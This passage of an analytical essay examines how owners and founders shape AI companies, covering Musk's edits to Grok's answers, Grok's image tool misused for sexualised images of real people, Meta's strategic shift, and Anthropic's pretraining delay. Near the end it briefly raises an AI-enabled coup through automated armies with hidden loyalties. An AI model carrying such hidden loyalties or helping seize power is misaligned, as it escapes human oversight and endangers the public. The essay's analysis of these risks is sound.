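Musk's own role is clearer in another case from 2025. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's long-standing concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

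The New York Times tested how far such changes went by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This method measures the effect of written instructions well but may miss changes xAI made through training. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

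Musk could therefore change one answer overnight but had much less success giving Grok a consistent political outlook. Nobody at xAI could overrule him, but a chief executive without a controlling stake could have ordered the same edit, and a board might not have cared about one answer. His control would matter more if he kept making such changes and they drove away customers, because a board he didn't control could then replace him.

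#### Looser limits on images

xAI released an image generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content in August 2025. Around the new year, X users began using Grok to alter photographs of real people, including some children, so that they appeared in sexual poses or almost naked. In January 2026 xAI first restricted the feature on X to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

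Musk ran xAI and promoted the image generator himself, so he could have insisted on tighter limits from the start. Because he controlled the company, no other shareholder could. But sexual content attracts users, and investors who wanted growth might have supported the looser limits too. Most of the victims had no contract with xAI or shares in it. Governments got the limits changed within weeks, probably faster than shareholders could have replaced a board.

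### Zuckerberg's new direction for Meta

Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered some researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

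Zuckerberg also became more cautious about releasing models openly. In 2024 he argued that openly available AI was best for the world because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Zuckerberg made these decisions as chief executive. Meta's directors could have refused to approve the Scale investment, but he had the votes to replace them. When Meta forecast even higher AI spending that October, its shares fell about 11% in a day, but he continued with his plans.

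Zuckerberg's voting power better explains why he could keep spending than why he wanted to spend so much, since Microsoft and Amazon, which have one vote per share, also spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. Even with that power, he sometimes gives way to investors. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, when investors disliked his spending on virtual reality, and that November he cut 11,000 jobs.

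The change in policy on openness matters more to the public. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and outside researchers can examine it. This makes it harder for a few people to keep the model to themselves. It also makes misuse harder to stop, because the company cannot take the weights back. Zuckerberg had a reasonable case for either policy, but he could make the choice alone for a company with billions of users.

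### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January.

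In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that "we" had decided this, without mentioning the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As chief executive, he could make such a decision himself, though a majority of Anthropic's directors could have overruled him. Public shareholders could not have blocked the delay.

The founders' 50.1% of the vote may have made Amodei more confident about announcing a delay so soon after the listing, but investors never tested that protection. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, ABC News reported, making each founder with 240 million shares about $3.5 billion richer on paper.

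The price rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Investors may have welcomed the delay, but they may also have been responding to rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that these rumours had circulated over the preceding weekend and that the company had not confirmed them.

Pressure from outside the company could also explain the delay. More than 100 people had protested at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. These critics could damage the company's reputation or make it harder to recruit researchers without a shareholder vote.

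#### How much the delay achieves

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected it to do much less for safety. Their model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though they thought this was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

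The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. During the delay, its staff can keep improving existing models and training methods, then apply what they learn to the new training run. For the same reason, the delay may shorten Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks, although customers might have to wait longer for the next model. Anthropic can also use the time to make its weights harder to steal, which the forecast does not measure.

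One LessWrong commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither offered inside evidence, but the first commenter's explanation would fit the small effect that Lifland's group predicts.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

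| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's medians assume that developers keep observing the waits as AI progress accelerates, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. If the forecasts are roughly right, the 14-day rule would have more effect than the six-week delay, but only if Anthropic keeps following it when rivals are catching up. Mowshowitz interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI. The two measures go somewhat further than that interpretation suggests, and the company could easily bear them.

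### How much the cases can prove

Six cases is a small sample, and four of them concern the same chatbot and owner. They are well known because they were unusual or controversial. An owner's decision to withhold a model, or to release it a month early, might never become public.

The cases show that an owner can change what a widely used model tells people within a day, and can redirect a giant company's AI work even when investors object. They also show that outsiders can still impose limits. Users exposed both the changes to Grok's instructions and its searches for Musk's opinions, and governments forced xAI to restrict its image tools.

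Cases like Anthropic's delay provide little evidence on whether founder control makes AI safer. Suppose that under one theory, founder-controlled companies would make such a delay 60% of the time, and under a rival theory, any company would do so 50% of the time. Someone who thought the theories equally likely should be only about 55% confident in the first after seeing Anthropic's delay. Seeing three independent cases in total would raise that to about 63%.

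The cases also provide little evidence for or against the possibility of an AI-enabled coup. Grok's problems show that developers can influence a model's opinions, sometimes by accident, but changing a chatbot's answer about fertility is very different from giving an automated army a hidden loyalty. Nobody has staged such a coup, but that is weak reassurance because the argument is about automated armies and AI more capable than today's.

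A better test of founder control would be a safety delay that cost a company many billions of dollars while investors demanded that it resume. If a founder with secure control kept the delay in place and a chief executive without extra votes ended one under similar pressure, that would be good evidence that founder control helps protect safety. The opposite result would be evidence against it. Anthropic's delay was much easier to maintain because its shares went up.
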